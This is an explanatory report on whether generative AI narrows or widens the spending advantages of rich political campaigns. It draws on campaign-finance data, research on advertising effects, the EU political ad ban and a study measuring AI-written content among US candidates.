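# Does generative AI narrow or widen spending advantages in political campaigns?

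## Campaign budgets and how a spending advantage is measured

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or video on request. It includes large language models (LLMs), which write text and run chatbots. Political campaigns use generative AI to draft emails, make advertisements and hold conversations with voters, work that used to need paid writers, film crews or callers. Websites and social networks also made campaigning cheaper, and people asked then, as they do now, whether a poor campaign could use the new medium to catch up with a rich one. In political science, equalization is the claim that a new medium weakens the lead of large and rich campaigns, and normalization is the claim that it reproduces that lead.

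Candidates for the US Congress spent about $3.7 billion over 2023 and 2024, according to the *Statistical Summary of 24-Month Campaign Activity of the 2023-2024 Election Cycle* (2025) from the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which regulates money in federal elections. The tracking firm AdImpact projected $10.8 billion in political advertising across all levels of office for the 2026 cycle, over 20 percent more than in 2022, according to OpenSecrets' *Are you ready another round of nonstop political ads?* (2026). A spending advantage is the amount by which one campaign outspends a rival. AI companies' donations to campaigns are a separate matter because they change how much money a candidate has, not what the money can do.

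### What a campaign buys

Campaigns spend most of their budgets on five things. Production means making a message, such as filming an advertisement, drafting an email or designing a leaflet. Distribution means getting it to voters through airtime, online ads, postage or text delivery. Data means mainly the voter file, a database of registered voters with contact details and estimated political leanings. Staff includes employees and outside consultants. Message testing means running experiments on several versions of a message to find the most persuasive one.

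Nobody knows exactly how campaigns divide their money among types of expense. Federal law requires them to describe each expense but sets no standard wording, so one treasurer may write "television ad" and another "media services". In *House and Senate Campaign Expenditures* (2010), the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, put the media share of House candidates' itemized spending anywhere from 8 to 38 percent, depending on which words it counted as media. The shares below are therefore approximate.

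In large races, distribution takes the largest share of spending. The newsletter writer cauldronllc, in *How to Spend A Billion Dollars*, sorted one billion-dollar campaign's FEC file by vendor and found that four firms that buy and produce media received $707 million, 61 percent of the total. Congressional races are cheaper, but their spending follows a similar pattern. Martin and Peskowitz (2017), in *Agency Problems in Political Campaigns*, compared FEC payments with Nielsen's records of television advertisements for 2010 to 2014 and found that airtime alone made up just over a quarter of all congressional campaign spending. Including the firms that make the advertisements and book the slots raised the share to 47 percent. LegBranch's *The who, what, when, where, and why of congressional campaign spending*, an analysis of 1.4 million House campaign payments from 2004 to 2016, found that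 advertising made up over three quarters of general-election spending in competitive districts. Campaigns for safe seats divide their spending more evenly among advertising, staff, consultants, travel and office costs.

Martin and Peskowitz's two figures give a rough ceiling on what AI could save on television production in a congressional race. They differ by about a fifth of the budget, and that fifth covers the consultants' commission, overhead and profit as well as production. Media consultants most commonly charge a percentage of what the client spends, so a cheaper film shoot doesn't reduce their commission on airtime. A spokesperson for the Republican senators' campaign committee told the news site NOTUS that AI "can save thousands of dollars and hours, if not days, of work." Saving thousands of dollars matters to a city council candidate but makes almost no difference in a contested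 Senate race.

Data appears to account for a small share of campaign spending. McKenna's *2024 Campaign Tech & Digital Spending* counts $107.5 million in federal payments to vendors of voter files and contact databases in the 2024 cycle, $53.7 million to texting firms and $12.4 million to analytics firms, against an estimated $15.9 billion in total spending. The voter-file and analytics payments together make up less than 1 percent of that total. This is an undercount, because much Republican data spending does not show up clearly in FEC filings and party committees pay some of their candidates' data costs. The filings have no standard category for message testing, so its share is unknown.

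Wesleyan Media Project's *Trump Mentioned in 55% of Congressional TV Airings* (2026) covers $2.2 billion of advertising in House, Senate and governor's races up to mid-June 2026. Local broadcast television received 43 percent of this distribution spending, connected TV (advertisements inside streaming services) 27 percent, social media and other online platforms 15 percent, and local cable 12 percent.

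Spending in small races varies widely, and the records are thinner. The Massachusetts campaign-finance regulator, OCPF, put average spending by city council candidates in 2025 at $59,257 in Boston and $2,546 in Fall River. In a Michigan council race, according to East Lansing Info's *How East Lansing City Council Candidates Made and Spent Campaign Money*, two candidates each spent roughly $8,000 on mailers, and one of them spent another $3,200 on 300 yard signs. A third candidate's entire reported spending, close to $6,500, went to a firm that sells voter information and consulting. Washington Public Disclosure Commission records break down the spending of a larger campaign, which totaled about $171,000: 19 percent went to management and consulting, 15 percent to postage, 14 percent to television, 10 percent to wages, 9 percent to digital advertising, and the remaining third or so to "other".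 Candidates for Virginia's House of Delegates now spend more on television than on any other campaigning cost. VPAP's *What Are the Biggest Campaigning Costs?* (2025) puts their donations to other candidates, parties and advocacy groups at about 22 percent of their spending, and none of that money goes toward reaching their own voters.

None of these small budgets has a separate figure for production, the part AI makes cheap. An LLM can write a leaflet and an image generator can lay it out, but the candidate still pays for paper, printing and stamps. In a $2,546 campaign, the candidate probably wrote the leaflet for nothing anyway. The case for a large saving is strongest among slightly larger campaigns, which could afford a little airtime but not a film crew. *The 2026 Midterms Are Where AI Meets the TV Ad* (2026), a commentary in the trade magazine Campaigns & Elections, argues that AI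 tools have cut the time needed to make a television advertisement from weeks to hours, which could open television to lower-level races that could never afford it. Campaigns still have to pay for airtime, though, and OpenSecrets warns that connected TV in particular can be too expensive for lesser-known candidates.

### Ratio, dollar gap and vote gap

A spending advantage can be measured as a ratio, a gap in dollars or a gap in votes. In the June 2026 run-off for the Republican nomination for governor of Georgia, Rick Jackson spent $20.6 million on advertising between May 25 and June 14 and Burt Jones spent $6.5 million, by the Wesleyan Media Project's count. The ratio was about 3.2 to 1 and the dollar gap was $14.1 million. If both men had spent twice as much, the ratio would have stayed the same and the dollar gap would have doubled. Whether that is a bigger advantage depends on how many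 votes the extra money wins, so the measure that ultimately matters is the vote gap, meaning the votes one campaign's spending wins minus the votes the other's wins. Unlike the ratio and the dollar gap, it can't be calculated from campaign filings. Jackson won the run-off, but we can't tell from that alone how many votes his spending won.

"Narrowing" can mean a lower ratio, a smaller dollar gap or a smaller vote gap, and the same change can reduce one and increase another. Many arguments about AI and campaign money go wrong because one side cites the ratio and the other cites the dollar gap.

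Measuring a spending advantage also requires deciding whose money to count. Outside groups, such as super PACs, spend on elections independently of the candidates, and in the 2026 Senate races they had outspent the candidates by nearly two to one by mid-June, $394 million to $210 million. A challenger with little money of their own may therefore be helped, or attacked, by well-funded groups. Outside groups also get less airtime per dollar. Martin and Peskowitz estimated that congressional candidates paid media firms $1.41 to $1.44 for each dollar's worth of airtime, while political action committees (PACs) paid $2.51 to $2.69. Candidates also learn to bargain. In a comparison of the same candidates across races, the consultants' markup fell by 38 percent once a candidate had run before. Spending totals therefore overstate how much airtime a first-time candidate gets. A consultant could likewise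 keep some of what AI saves on production, and newcomers are the clients least able to prevent it.

### A worked example with invented budgets

In a hypothetical example, a small campaign has $50,000 and spends $15,000 of it on production, while a large campaign has $5 million and spends $250,000 on production. For simplicity, both spend the rest on distribution, with nothing for staff, data or testing. AI then cuts production costs by 90 percent, and both campaigns move the savings into distribution.

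| Invented budgets | Distribution before | Distribution after |
|---|---|---|
| Small campaign | $35,000 | $48,500 |
| Large campaign | $4,750,000 | $4,975,000 |
| Ratio | about 136:1 | about 103:1 |
| Dollar gap | $4,715,000 | $4,926,500 |

The ratio falls by a quarter because the small campaign saved more relative to its size. Its distribution budget rose 39 percent, compared with 5 percent for the large campaign. The dollar gap still grows by $211,500 because the large campaign saved far more in cash.

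The effect of cheaper production on the ratio of the campaigns' distribution budgets depends on the share each spends on production. If a campaign has budget *B* and spends a share *p* of it on production, its distribution budget is *B*(1 − *p*) before AI cuts production costs by 90 percent and *B*(1 − 0.1*p*) after. The ratio of total budgets here is 100:1, but the ratio of distribution budgets starts at about 136:1 because the small campaign spends 30 percent of its budget on production and the large one spends 5 percent. Even free production would only lower that ratio to 100:1. If both campaigns spent the same share on production, the ratio would not change and the dollar gap would still grow. If the large campaign spent the bigger share, on polished films for instance, AI would raise the ratio.

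Measuring the advantage in votes requires a rule that converts distribution dollars into votes. If votes follow the logarithm of distribution spending, each doubling of the money adds the same number of votes. The vote gap then depends only on the ratio of the two campaigns' spending, and it shrinks by 5.7 percent as that ratio falls from 135.7 to 102.6 (the natural logarithms are 4.91 and 4.63). If votes instead follow the square root of spending, four times the money wins twice the votes, and the gap grows by 0.9 percent, from 1,992 to 2,010 in arbitrary units. Both rules have diminishing returns, but the first implies that AI helped the small campaign and the second implies that it did not. More generally, if votes follow spending raised to some power, the gap shrinks for powers below about 0.41 and grows for powers above it. With no diminishing returns, the vote gap grows by 4.5 percent,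 the same as the dollar gap.

Besides making production cheaper, AI could make messages more persuasive, either for every campaign or only for the one with the data to tune them. It could also lower the price of each voter contact, for example by replacing a paid caller with a chatbot. The table applies each change alone to the original budgets.

| Change (invented figures) | Ratio of distribution spending | Dollar gap | Vote gap, logarithm | Vote gap, square root |
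|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production costs 90% less | 136:1 → 103:1 | +$211,500 | −5.7% | +0.9% |
| Both sides' messages win 20% more votes | same | same | +20% | +20% |
| Only the large campaign's messages do | same | same | grows | +22% |
| Each contact costs half as much for both | same | same | same | +41% |

In the second row, both campaigns gain equally in persuasiveness, which is neutral in spending terms. But the campaign with more reach (the number of voters who receive a message) applies the gain to more voters, so its lead in votes grows by the full 20 percent under either rule.

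The effect of a lower price per contact is harder to predict. Halving the price doubles the number of contacts each side can buy. If votes grow with the logarithm of contacts, both sides gain the same number of votes and the gap doesn't change, but if they grow with the square root, the gap widens by 41 percent. Both rules let votes grow without limit, which can't happen in a real electorate. If the large campaign has already reached every voter it wants as often as is useful, cheaper contacts don't help it, and the small campaign can close some of the gap. This is probably the most hopeful case for poor campaigns, but it requires a large rival that has run out of useful things to buy.

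### What a campaign dollar earns

*The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw, 2022) provides the best evidence on television, covering over 4,500 races between 2000 and 2018. Campaigns buy more airtime where they expect to do well, so a simple comparison of races would make advertising look more powerful than it is. The study instead compared neighbouring counties in the same state but in different television markets, where similar voters were exposed to different numbers of advertisements. It estimated how a lead of 100 airings over the last two months affected a candidate's share of the two-party vote.

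The effects of advertising are small, but larger in races for less prominent offices. A 100-airing lead added about 0.02 percentage points in a presidential race, 0.04 to 0.06 in a Senate race, 0.08 to 0.09 in a House race and about 0.35 in a race for state treasurer. Sides and colleagues put the cost per vote at about $365 for president, $200 for the Senate and $125 for governor, so a $2 million advertising lead in a Senate race brings about 10,000 votes. Jörg Spenkuch and David Toniatti had earlier estimated $170 per vote for the 2008 presidential race, so the cost is far from settled. "The effects of advertising are small and go away quickly," Vavreck said in The New Republic's *Do Political Ads Even Work*, adding that small effects can still decide a close race.

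Their most relevant finding for the worked example is that they saw few signs of diminishing returns. Vote share rose with the advertising lead in a roughly straight line, and returns fell off only at very high volumes, where the two sides usually match each other anyway. If that pattern held even for tiny budgets, the dollar gap would be the measure to use, and cheaper production would slightly widen the large campaign's lead. At $200 a vote, the invented vote gap would go from 23,575 to about 24,630.

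These estimates may well not hold for the smallest campaigns, because they describe campaigns that could afford to be on the air, with some 400 airings a side in the average House race. A campaign with $35,000 mostly falls below that range. The authors explain the larger effects in lower-level races by saying that advertising changed minds mainly by telling people about candidates they did not know. In the surveys they used, 47 percent of respondents could not place House candidates on a left–right scale, against 15 percent for presidential candidates. This explanation also suggests that an unknown candidate's first messages could have more effect than later ones.

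This idea has a long history in the study of Congress. In *The Effects of Campaign Spending in Congressional Elections* (1978), Gary Jacobson argued that challengers' spending is strongly related to their vote, while incumbents' spending hardly matters. An incumbent (the candidate who holds the office) starts out well known, but a challenger has to spend money to become known. If Jacobson was right, the small campaign's extra $13,500 in the worked example should win far more votes per dollar than the large campaign's extra $225,000, at least if the small campaign is the challenger's.

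Incumbents spend most when they are in danger of losing, so their spending is associated with bad results even if it helps. Donald Green and Jonathan Krasno, in *Salvation for the Spendthrift Incumbent* (1988), adjusted for this and for the quality of the challenger, and found that incumbents' spending was about as effective as challengers'. Strong challengers attract donors and would win more votes regardless, so Steven Levitt's 1994 study of House elections looked only at rematches between the same two candidates and compared changes in spending with changes in the result. Levitt found that challengers' spending had about a tenth of the effect estimated in earlier studies, and that spending had very little effect for either incumbents or challengers. The popular statistic that the higher spender wins over 90 percent of House races, which LegBranch repeats, is a poor measure of the effect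 of spending because likely winners attract more money and most House seats are safe.

Levitt did not settle the question, because most badly beaten challengers do not run again, which makes rematches an unusual sample. But the claim that a challenger's dollar wins many more votes than an incumbent's is weaker than it looked in 1978, and a case for AI as an equalizer should not rely heavily on it.

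The evidence that campaigns persuade voters is even weaker for direct contact than for television. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, pooled 40 field experiments, in which campaigns contact some voters and leave a comparison group alone, and added nine of their own. The average effect on whom people voted for in general elections was zero in both sets. They found two exceptions. Contact long before election day had an effect, but it faded. Contact also had an effect when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign invested heavily in finding persuadable voters. These results conflict less with those of Sides and colleagues than they seem to, because Kalla and Broockman had few experiments on television to draw on, and most field experiments cannot detect an effect of a few hundredths of a point.

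If ordinary contact persuades nobody, making it cheaper helps neither side, and the scarce skill is finding voters who can be persuaded. In a summary for campaigns, Kalla and Broockman report that the canvassing organisation Working America ran experiments early in the 2016 race to learn which voters were persuadable, then sent its canvassers to them. In one state, this gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than targeting by polls, experience and intuition. Campaigns need enough money to run such experiments to get this kind of gain.

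## Earlier cheap channels: websites, Twitter and Facebook advertising

Candidates began putting up websites in the mid-1990s, opening free social media accounts in about 2005 and buying small amounts of Facebook advertising in the 2010s. These channels are the closest precedent for generative AI, and researchers have had time to study who gained from them. Their findings conflict, partly because the channels made different things cheap. Websites made it cheaper to publish a message but didn't bring voters to it, while Facebook ads also made it cheaper to reach them.

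### Websites and the start of the debate

Anthony Corrado and Charles Firestone made the equalization claim in 1996, arguing that small parties could use the internet to escape the disadvantages they faced in newspapers and on television. Rachel Gibson and Stephen Ward found some support for this in the 1997 British general election. Michael Margolis and David Resnick argued for the normalization view in 2000, and most studies of party websites over the next decade supported it. As more voters went online, large parties invested in sites that held more information and gave visitors more ways to take part and donate.

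Gibson and McAllister (2015) point out in *Normalising or Equalising Party Competition?* that comparing websites settles little by itself. Equalization predicts that small parties will match large ones online and win votes by doing so, while normalization predicts that large parties will have better online campaigns and win votes with them.

Matthew Hindman's *The Myth of Digital Democracy* (2009) suggests why cheap publishing might change so little. Hindman mapped the links between political websites and found that a handful of sites on each topic attracted most of them. Because visitors and search engines both follow links, those few sites also got most of the readers. Publishing had become almost free, but an audience was as hard to get as before.

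Gibson and McAllister tested both halves of the debate with surveys of candidates in four Australian elections from 2001 to 2010. They compared the Liberal–National coalition and Labor with the much smaller Greens.

| Share of Australian candidates using | Liberal–National | Labor | Greens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal website, 2001 | 56% | 41% | 26% |
| Personal website, 2010 | 83% | 69% | 31% |
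| Social networking sites, 2010 | 48% | 49% | 62% |

The website gap widened. A personal site needed a domain name, original content and, increasingly, a professional designer, while Facebook and Twitter were free and came with templates. The Greens' lead on social networks is not statistically significant and could be due to chance, but they had at least caught up.

Gibson and McAllister then related each candidate's share of first-preference votes to the online tools the candidate used, allowing for incumbency, party workers, traditional campaigning and several other factors. Labor candidates with a personal website did 2.36 percentage points better than those without one. Green candidates with a website did no better than those without one, but those who used more social media tools did better by about 0.38 points for each standard deviation of extra use.

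Both numbers are uncertain because the samples were small, at 134 Labor and 197 Green candidates, and the Labor result is significant only by a loose test. Candidates who build good websites probably run better campaigns in other ways too. Liberal and National candidates who used more social media did worse, and Gibson and McAllister suspect that some hopeless candidates turned to it as a last resort. They conclude that the overall trend was towards normalization, with social media helping small parties a little.

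### Twitter and donations to new politicians

The best evidence for equalization concerns fundraising. In *Social media and political contributions*, Petrova, Sen and Yildirim studied what happened to donations when candidates for the US Congress opened Twitter accounts. A simple before-and-after comparison would mislead because politicians may join Twitter just as their campaigns gather pace, when donations would rise anyway. The researchers therefore compared the change in weekly donations from places with high Twitter use with the change from places with low use. A campaign that was only gathering pace should attract more money from both.

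Over a campaign, joining Twitter raised donations by 0.7 to 2 percent for politicians overall and by 1 to 3.1 percent for those who had never won a seat in Congress. The effect for experienced politicians was negligible. An earlier version of the work, summarised on the economics research site VoxEU, covered 1,814 politicians from 2009 to 2014 and counted only donations of $1,000 or less. It found no jump in campaign spending, television advertising or news coverage when a politician joined.

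By these estimates, a newcomer who would otherwise raise $200,000 in small donations gains $2,000 to $6,200. The account is free, so this is a good return, but the money would buy only 10 to 31 votes at the $200 per vote that Sides and colleagues estimated for Senate advertising.

The money came mainly from people who had never given to the candidate before. House candidates gained more than Senate candidates, who tend to be better known, and candidates in states with low newspaper circulation gained more than those in states with high circulation. This suggests that Twitter helped candidates by making people aware of them. Television advertising also seems to do more for unknown candidates.

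### Who advertised on Facebook

Erika Franklin Fowler, Travis Ridout and colleagues compared television and Facebook advertising by nearly 7,300 candidates in the 2018 US elections. According to Washington State University's summary, *Facebook political ads more partisan, less negative than TV* (2020), about 6,000 of these candidates advertised only on Facebook, a little over 1,000 used both, and 242 used only television. Fewer than one in ten state legislative candidates advertised on television, while roughly four in ten advertised on Facebook. In those races, challengers were more likely than incumbents to buy Facebook ads.

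Television was too expensive for these candidates mainly because advertisers pay to reach a whole media market, including everyone who lives outside the district. Facebook sells impressions in tiny amounts and can limit them to the district. The researchers estimated that a congressional candidate whose district matched the television market would spend about $890,000 less on Facebook than on television. A candidate whose district made up only a very small part of the market would spend about the same on both.

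Facebook did let far more candidates advertise, but the study doesn't measure whether the ads won votes, and it leaves out spending by outside groups. In total, candidates still spent about ten times as much on television as on Facebook. They used Facebook mostly to ask existing supporters for donations, email addresses or attendance at a rally, and television to reach undecided voters. A state legislative candidate with $500 of Facebook ads could therefore find supporters cheaply, but had less help with undecided voters.

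### Why the findings differ

Some of the disagreement comes down to timing. In 2004, 34 percent of Australian Green candidates rated the internet as an important campaign medium, against 12 percent of Labor candidates and 9 percent of Liberals and Nationals. By 2010, more than half of the candidates in both large groups also rated it as important. A small party's head start lasts only until its rivals take the channel seriously, and the rivals then have more to spend on it. The Howard Dean and Barack Obama campaigns both adopted social media early, and many people credited it for Dean's early success in the 2004 Democratic presidential primaries and Obama's win over Hillary Clinton in 2008.

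Petrova and colleagues also measured what one politician gained from joining Twitter while many others were still off it. If everyone joins, newcomers compete with each other for the same donors' attention, and the gain may shrink. But experienced politicians gained almost nothing from joining, so newcomers could still end up slightly better off relative to them.

Paid and unpaid reach also favour different campaigns. Unpaid reach goes to people who can hold an audience, and Hindman's work suggests that few can. Anyone with a few dollars can buy paid reach, but a larger budget buys more of it. Facebook advertising could therefore give thousands of candidates their first chance to advertise while doing little to narrow the gap between two rivals who both bought it.

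Generative AI is closer to the website than to the Facebook ad because it cuts production costs but not distribution costs. The comparison isn't exact, since a candidate today can pay Facebook a small sum to deliver an AI-made video, while a candidate with a website in 2001 had no such cheap way to distribute it.

### How an auction sets the price of reach

Facebook sells political ads by auction rather than at fixed prices. Each time there is room for an ad in someone's feed, its software runs an auction among the advertisers who want to reach that person. Each advertiser's total is its bid multiplied by the predicted chance that the user will respond, plus a score for the ad's quality. The highest total wins. If the software predicts that a conservative voter is three times as likely to respond to a conservative campaign's ad as to a liberal one's, then, leaving quality aside, the liberal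 campaign must bid three times as much to win the same slot.

*Ad Delivery Algorithms* (2019) reports experiments in which researchers bought Facebook ads for Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders. Facebook delivered the Trump ads mostly to conservatives and the Sanders ads mostly to liberals. Showing users an ad they disagreed with cost two to three times as much as showing them one they agreed with.

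To test whether users' reactions caused the skew, the researchers also ran ads that looked identical to users. Anyone who clicked landed on the FEC's website, but when Facebook's computers checked the link, they received either a Trump page or a Sanders page. The skew and the price differences remained, so Facebook's software must have been acting on its own classification of the ads. As the University of Auckland's *Who decides which political ads you see online?* (2026) explains, a party can therefore choose a broad audience and still reach a disproportionate number of men, younger voters or people who already agree with it.

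Campaigns pay this premium, regardless of their budget, when they try to persuade the other side's voters. The candidate who most needs those voters is the challenger in a district that leans the other way. That challenger pays more per useful impression than the incumbent and usually has less money.

Direct comparisons of what rival campaigns paid are less clear. US rules stop television and radio stations from charging rival candidates different rates, but they don't cover prices set by auction, as on Facebook. The news outlet The Markup found in 2020 that Facebook had charged Joe Biden's campaign more than Trump's. According to *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* (2021), the difference cost Biden millions of dollars. *How Algorithms Shape the Distribution of Political Advertising* (2022) reports the opposite, with Trump's ads costing more per impression than Biden's. The two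 campaigns ran different ads for different audiences, so neither result shows what Facebook would have charged each of them for the same ad and audience.

Controlled tests get around that problem. Before the Dutch municipal elections of March 2022, researchers placed 135 ads for three parties with the same budgets, texts and images. Their paper, *Investigating the Meta ad delivery algorithm with Dutch political parties*, reports clear price differences between the parties. In a larger test in the 2024 European Parliament election, described in *United in Diversity, Divided by Algorithms?*, Votta, Kruschinski and colleagues had 30 parties in eight countries run the same get-out-the-vote ads from their official accounts, each with a budget of €1 a day.

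Within a country, parties paid up to 27 percent more or less than one another, but the average difference was only 4 percent. Accounts that had spent more on ads tended to pay higher prices, which slightly helps small parties. The much larger premium in the Trump and Sanders experiments came from trying to reach hostile users, and a neutral reminder to vote should provoke less hostility. Votta and colleagues also spent very little on their ads, and the price differences may not be the same for a party spending millions. Still, a 4 percent difference in price is small compared with the differences in parties' budgets.

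Ad prices were low. *Gender-based discrepancies in the algorithmic delivery of political ads on social media* (2026) covers more than 110,000 ads by 968 candidates and 453 parties in the same election. The ads cost over €23 million in total and got more than 5 billion unique views, or roughly €4.60 per thousand views.

### The end of political advertising on Meta and Google in the EU

The EU market for political ads on Facebook, Instagram and YouTube closed in the autumn of 2025. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, confirmed in *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025) that it had stopped delivering political, electoral and social issue ads in the European Union on 6 October. Google announced in *An update on political advertising in the European Union* that it would stop too, including paid political promotions on YouTube. Both companies withdrew because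 they decided it was too difficult to comply with the Transparency and Targeting of Political Advertising regulation, which applied from 10 October. The regulation requires detailed disclosure and restricts targeting but doesn't prohibit political ads. Politicians can still post on the platforms for free.

In Hungary, the removal of cheap paid reach hurt the richest campaign, whereas it should have hurt poor campaigns most if such reach had been an equalizer. *Political campaigning on social media in the “post-reality” and post-advertisement era* (2026), by the Hungarian research institute Political Capital, puts spending by Fidesz, then the governing party, and its allies at €9.2 million in the first nine months of 2025. That was 87 percent of all political advertising on Meta and Google in the country. Péter Magyar, the leader of the opposition Tisza party, had not bought a political ad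 since entering politics in February 2024, and according to DW he had the highest unpaid reach every month.

Fidesz tried to replace the ads by having its politicians post more often. About 60,000 supporters joined an online group called Fight Club to share and comment on their posts, and journalists found some 2,000 fake Facebook pages and profiles boosting them. Pro-government groups also produced large numbers of AI-generated videos, many about war. Tisza candidates had fewer followers but drew twice as many reactions. A later count by Political Capital found that Magyar's 50 most popular Facebook posts got 4.8 million interactions, against 2.8 million for Viktor Orbán, the Fidesz prime minister.

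Tisza won the election in April 2026. Telex's *Polish analysis finds that Orbán has lost the digital battle against Magyar* (2026) quotes analysts who link Orbán's online decline to the end of paid ads. That change took away most of Fidesz's paid reach, while Magyar's unpaid reach didn't depend on ads, but nobody has isolated the effect of the change on the vote. The Hungarian case is better evidence for the narrower claim that a campaign with plenty of money and a large supply of cheap AI content could not replace the reach it had been buying.

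Money could still buy some reach illegitimately. Political Capital found that AI-generated videos got past the platforms' filters more easily than other political ads. One page with a few hundred followers ran 380 ads, and some of its videos got hundreds of thousands of views. Enforcement was also patchy in the Netherlands. University of Amsterdam researchers checked about 7,000 ads in early 2026 and found over 500 by parties and local candidates, according to Dutch News' *Meta’s own ban on political advertising “is not working”*.

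In Germany, the end of political ads mostly hurt the large centrist parties. Political advertisers there spent around €14 million in the three months before the 2025 federal election, according to *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU's political ad regulation* by Who Targets Me, a group that tracks online political advertising. The far-right AfD accounted for 2.75 percent of that, or less than €400,000. The Greens spent about ten times as much as the AfD, and the Christian Democrats and Social Democrats about five times as much each. Who Targets Me argues that the end of ads probably helped the AfD in the later state election in Saxony-Anhalt, but it doesn't test this. The AfD also isn't representative of poor parties in general, because it was already unusually good at reaching people without paying.

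In eight of ten EU countries, centre-left and centre-right parties together accounted for at least half of political ad spending on Meta, according to *What data reveals about Meta and Google's political ad ban* (2025), a commentary from the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc. The commentary also argues that a ban replaces one inequality with another, since reach now depends more on posts that provoke people. In the Netherlands, two far-right members of parliament gained unpaid reach with cheap AI images by secretly running a page of AI-generated racist images and attacks on politicians. The page drew more engagement than any other political page on Facebook, including those of national politicians, until a scandal forced them to delete it.

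Small parties that had relied on cheap ads also lost out. Denk, a Dutch party that mostly represents minority communities, used to pay Facebook to find people interested in Arabic pop music, Turkish television dramas and couscous. One complaint in Bloomberg's *Dutch Far Right Gets Unexpected Boost From AI, Political Ad Ban* (2025) was that "Meta created an online level playing field, which now has completely disappeared." AlgoSoc lists parties for pensioners and animal rights, and little-known local candidates, among the others that lose out. Larger parties could move their money elsewhere. The liberal party D66 ran a €2.4 million campaign in the Dutch election that month, and attention in Dutch political advertising has shifted back to traditional media, according to Votta's *Political Ad Spend Tracker*. Denk would have to pay for a whole television audience to reach the few viewers it used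 to find on Facebook.

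## AI-written text and images among 12,977 American candidates, 2023–2025

In *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026) looked for AI-made text and images on American candidates' websites and in their X posts and emails. They found that candidates with twelve times as much money used AI only slightly more. Well-funded candidates therefore have no lead in generative AI comparable to the one Australia's large parties had over the Greens in personal websites.

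### How the researchers scored each campaign

Gueorguieva and colleagues listed 12,977 candidates for Congress, state legislatures, governor, state attorney general and mayor, keeping the top two finishers where more than two ran in a general election. They found 8,171 campaign websites, 4,246 X accounts and 2,076 emails. When a campaign had taken its site down, they looked for a saved copy in the Internet Archive. They kept the home page, the pages about the candidate and the policy pages from each site. They also kept X posts from five months before election day to one month after.

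Pangram, a commercial detector, then scored each text of at least 70 tokens (words or fragments of words) from 0 (no AI help) to 1 (written entirely by AI). OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini classified each image as AI-generated or not.

A candidate's overall score combines an average for text with an average for images. The text average gives longer texts more weight, and the image average is simply the share of images that GPT-5.4-mini judged to be AI-made. The researchers weight the two averages by the number of texts and images:

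score = (texts ÷ all items) × text average + (images ÷ all items) × image average

Suppose a candidate has three web pages of equal length, one scoring 0.6 and the others 0, and seven images on X, one of them AI-made. The text average is 0.2, the image average is 0.14, and the score is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.14, or about 0.16.

The study's measure of the "magnitude" of AI use is the proportion of a campaign's published items made with AI. Two campaigns that each used AI for a tenth of their items get the same score, even if one published 1 AI-made item out of 10 and the other 100 out of 1,000. A rich campaign that posts more than a poor one will therefore have more AI content even if their scores are the same.

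### Money, incumbency and AI use

Pangram detected AI in 7.6 percent of the texts, and GPT-5.4-mini detected it in 6.1 percent of the images. Emails had the lowest rate, at 3.7 percent, though they came from only 289 candidates. Average scores rose between 2024 and 2025, for example from 0.055 to 0.089 in state senate races. But few states hold legislative elections in odd-numbered years, so the two averages cover different places. The steepest rise, in US House races, is based on 12 candidates in special elections.

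Money, incumbency and office are hard to separate, because incumbents usually raise more than challengers and candidates for Congress raise more than candidates for a state legislature. The researchers therefore fitted a statistical model to 6,285 Republicans and Democrats running for Congress or a state legislature to estimate how much the score changes with one characteristic while the others stay the same.

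| Comparison | Difference in score | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbents against challengers | −0.014 | −20% |
| Open-seat candidates against challengers | −0.005 | −7% |
| Congressional against state legislative candidates | +0.010 | +16% |
| Republicans against Democrats | +0.003 | +5% |
| Funding of $237,907 against $19,581 | +0.002 | +4% |

A quarter of the candidates raised less than $19,581 and a quarter raised more than $237,907. If the score is read as a share of words, candidates at these two funding levels differ by about two words in every thousand, while incumbents and challengers differ by 14. Gueorguieva and colleagues had suspected that a shortage of money might push campaigns towards AI, but better-funded candidates scored slightly higher. The difference by funding was about the same size for incumbents as for challengers.

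This is good evidence that a small budget doesn't keep a campaign from using AI. It is much weaker evidence that AI helps poor campaigns catch up, since their richer rivals use it just as much. The challengers' higher score is the only result that fits equalization, and it may just reflect newer website text. Incumbents can reuse text from earlier campaigns, some of it written before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, while first-time challengers have to write their sites from scratch. The researchers had no dates for the text, so they could not tell whether this or a greater willingness to use AI explained the difference.

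The higher score for congressional candidates appears to conflict with *Political Machines*, a University of Texas at Austin report in which Martin, Jackson and colleagues (2024) concluded that local campaigns were more likely than national ones to use generative AI. Campaigns & Elections' *How AI Could Reshape Down-Ballot Campaigns* attributes much of the difference to large campaigns' greater fear of a public failure. The Texas team based its conclusion on interviews conducted between January and April 2024, not on a count of campaigns. Hendrix (2024), in *How Are Political Campaigners in the US Using Generative AI?*, lists 21 interviewees, including 12 consultants and one candidate.

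Both findings could be right if large campaigns are no longer afraid to use AI. One Democratic consultant told Campaigns & Elections about plans to try AI in local races before pitching it to Senate or presidential clients. Local campaigns' head start would then be short-lived, as the Australian Greens' early lead online was.

### Detector errors and missing campaigns

The image results are the least reliable part of the study. The researchers tested GPT-5.4-mini on 340 images, half of them AI-made according to labels from an earlier study. It agreed with the labels in 78.3 percent of cases, missed AI-made images in 16.5 percent and wrongly flagged real ones in 5.2 percent. Since only half of the test images were real, it wrongly flagged about one real image in ten. It flagged only 6.1 percent of the candidates' images, so its false-alarm rate must be lower on campaign material than in the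 test, but false alarms could still make up a good part of that 6.1 percent.

Pangram is more reliable, and the researchers cite independent tests in which it rarely mistook human writing for AI. It is more likely to miss AI text that a person has reworked. A campaign whose press secretary rewrites AI drafts in the candidate's voice could therefore score lower than one whose only volunteer posts them unedited. If so, the study understates AI use in well-staffed campaigns, and some of the gap between incumbents and challengers comes from differences in editing.

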